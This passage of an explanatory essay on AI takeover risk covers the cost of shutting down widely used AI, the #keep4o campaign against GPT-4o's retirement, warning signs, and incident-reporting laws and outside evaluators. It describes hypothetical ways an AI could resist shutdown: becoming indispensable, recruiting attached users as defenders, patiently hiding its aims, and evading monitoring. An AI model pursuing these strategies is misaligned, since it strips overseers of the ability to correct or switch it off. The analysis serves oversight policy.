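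For the near future, the case for making human plotters the first concern seems strong. Companies are trying to build AI that obeys, and many people in history have wanted to rule. The evidence that AI seeks power for itself is much weaker. If the plotters' AI stayed obedient, a few people would still control it, but that would do little for everyone else. If it stopped obeying them, the coup would become a takeover by AI.

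### Switching an AI off

People can switch off an AI that runs only on its developer's servers, and companies retire such models all the time. Shutting down an AI to stop a takeover becomes harder when people depend on it, when copies of it run in many places, or when people defend it.

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. To switch off an AI that many people depend on, a government might have to cause similar disruption deliberately, and probably on uncertain evidence.

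Suppose a dangerous AI would do $100 billion of damage, and switching it off would prevent all of it. If shutdown costs $1 billion, it is worth doing once officials think the chance that the AI is dangerous is above 1 per cent. That threshold rises to 20 per cent if so many businesses rely on the AI that shutdown costs $20 billion. An AI can therefore make shutdown harder to justify just by being useful. Keeping older systems ready to take over would lower the cost of shutdown, but companies have to pay for those systems even in years when nothing goes wrong.

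If copies of an AI are running in many places, many people have to act to stop them instead of one. In January 2021 police in several countries took down Emotet, a network of infected computers that criminals used to spread other harmful software, but it was back by November. Emotet ran on ordinary machines, and its human operators were still free. A copy of a large AI model needs specialised chips and somebody to pay for them, so the authorities would have fewer places to search, as long as the countries with the chips cooperated.

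### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

The best-documented case of people defending an AI model is the campaign to keep GPT-4o. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI soon brought the model back for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), but retired it six months later.

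| Date | What happened to GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI replaces it with GPT-5 in ChatGPT |
| Within days | It returns for paying users |
| 29 January 2026 | OpenAI announces its retirement |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI removes it from regular use in ChatGPT |
| 3 April 2026 | Business customers lose it in their customised versions of ChatGPT |
| 14 January 2027 | Date set for removing it from the service that software developers use |

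The April date comes from OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and the last one from Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025. About 13 per cent described relying on GPT-4o for work or similar tasks, and 27 per cent expressed emotional attachment. One user had built a creative business around the model, and others wrote that they had lost a friend.

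Losing the choice also seems to have mattered. Of the posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52 per cent also talked about users' rights, compared with 15 per cent of posts that said little or nothing about lost choice. The higher figure comes from only 31 posts, so it is weak evidence. If the pattern holds up, it is a problem for safety, because a company can soften a planned retirement by giving notice and letting people choose when to move, but it cannot do this if it has to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency.

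Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the campaign for longer and collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37 per cent mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, and 28 per cent said that nothing else was as good. Only about 2 per cent of the discussion was mainly about moving to an alternative.

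Both studies looked only at posts with the campaign's hashtag, so they show why supporters cared but not how many users agreed. The posts in Wu's study came from 6,270 accounts, which averaged about ten posts each. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day by January. That figure understates the model's popularity among people who could use it, because most ChatGPT users do not pay and so did not have access to it. Even so, a small and determined group had helped to persuade the company to reverse its decision in August.

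The campaign was organised by people who liked or relied on GPT-4o, not by GPT-4o itself, and OpenAI made the final decision both times. Human defenders delayed the removal by 190 days. Wu found that posting peaked around the retirement in February, but the company still went ahead. OpenAI said that by then it had made its newer models warmer and most people had switched to them.

The delay matters because safety can be a reason to retire a model. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model built to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. Wu quotes a member of OpenAI's technical staff who called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon. An AI seeking defenders would have advantages this campaign lacked, because it could work out from private conversations which users were most attached to it and ask all of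 them for help on the same day.

Some supporters of GPT-4o now want OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), reports that a supporter proposed this in October. Anyone with suitable hardware could then run GPT-4o, and OpenAI could never withdraw it again. This may do little harm with an old model, but if users won the same concession for a dangerous one, its developer could no longer switch it off everywhere.

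### Warning signs and small failures

Karnofsky expects some warning signs before an AI takeover but doubts they would be enough. He compares it to civil wars and revolutions, which also have warning signs, but in which people quickly start fighting once they see a chance to succeed together. In Leipzig, East Germany, several thousand people marched against the government on 25 September 1989. About 70,000 marched two weeks later, and a month after that the Berlin Wall was open. The government had seen the early marches but still could not stop what followed. AI systems that were each waiting for others to act might similarly look harmless until most of them acted.

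The opposing view is that small failures will prompt people to correct AI before it causes a large one. There is evidence for this. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering. After the incidents of 2026, Anthropic cut off live web access in its internal evaluations, and its newer models took severely harmful actions less often in a recreated test. Aviation became very safe in much the same way, as investigators studied crashes and near misses and airlines changed their procedures.

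Which view is right depends largely on whether a dangerous AI would fail in small ways first. A reckless AI probably would, as those of 2026 did, but a patient one might not. Suppose that 100 models are dangerous, 90 of them careless and 10 patient, and that developers find and fix all the careless ones. Incidents fall to zero, which looks like complete success, but the 10 patient models are still in use. A lack of incidents is reassuring only if investigators can also find models that hide their aims.

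People can also see a warning and get used to it. Engineers found damage to the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets after several flights. NASA kept flying, partly because the damage had not yet caused a disaster, and in January 1986 a seal failed and destroyed the shuttle Challenger. AI incidents that end without serious harm could make people complacent in the same way.

Correcting mistakes also takes time. Anthropic needed more than a month to replace its first explanation of the security incidents with a better one, even though it had the records and wanted to understand what had happened. If AI greatly speeds up technological progress, people may have less time for each decision. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which the last century's events happen ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would then have lasted 31 hours instead of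 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

### What helps outsiders notice

Until recently, outsiders learned about a dangerous incident inside an AI company only if the company or a whistleblower chose to tell them. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, protects whistleblowers and requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

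These duties cover less than their names suggest. The California law, as enacted in 2025, counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An AI that quietly saved money or won over a few officials would probably not meet either condition. Neither would the false police tip in Philadelphia, which Anthropic took more than two months to find and report.

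The California law also applies only to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less, so the company might not have to report an incident with one of those. The reporting deadline starts only when a company discovers an incident, so incidents that go undiscovered are never reported. The reports are confidential, although the state is due to publish anonymous summaries from 2027.

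Outside evaluators could find some of what companies miss. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR much the same access as its own employees, and compared the six to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports. In November OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which examines an agreed part of its work. Such access can lead to public criticism. For example, METR has said that Anthropic's risk report from August understated how much the company's AI development had sped up.

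Unlike bank examiners, who have legal authority, these evaluators are there because the companies invited them. Both companies can redact confidential material, and OpenAI can also ask for a delay before publication. Like Anthropic's own staff, the six people from METR have to rely largely on software to follow what the agents do. They also see little of what an AI does once a customer has given it a bank card and staff.

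If evaluators found an AI secretly gathering money or helpers, they could warn the company and, within the limits of their agreements, the public, but they could not switch the AI off. California's law relies on fines and does not give the state that authority either, so the decision would normally remain with the company whose customers were paying for the AI.
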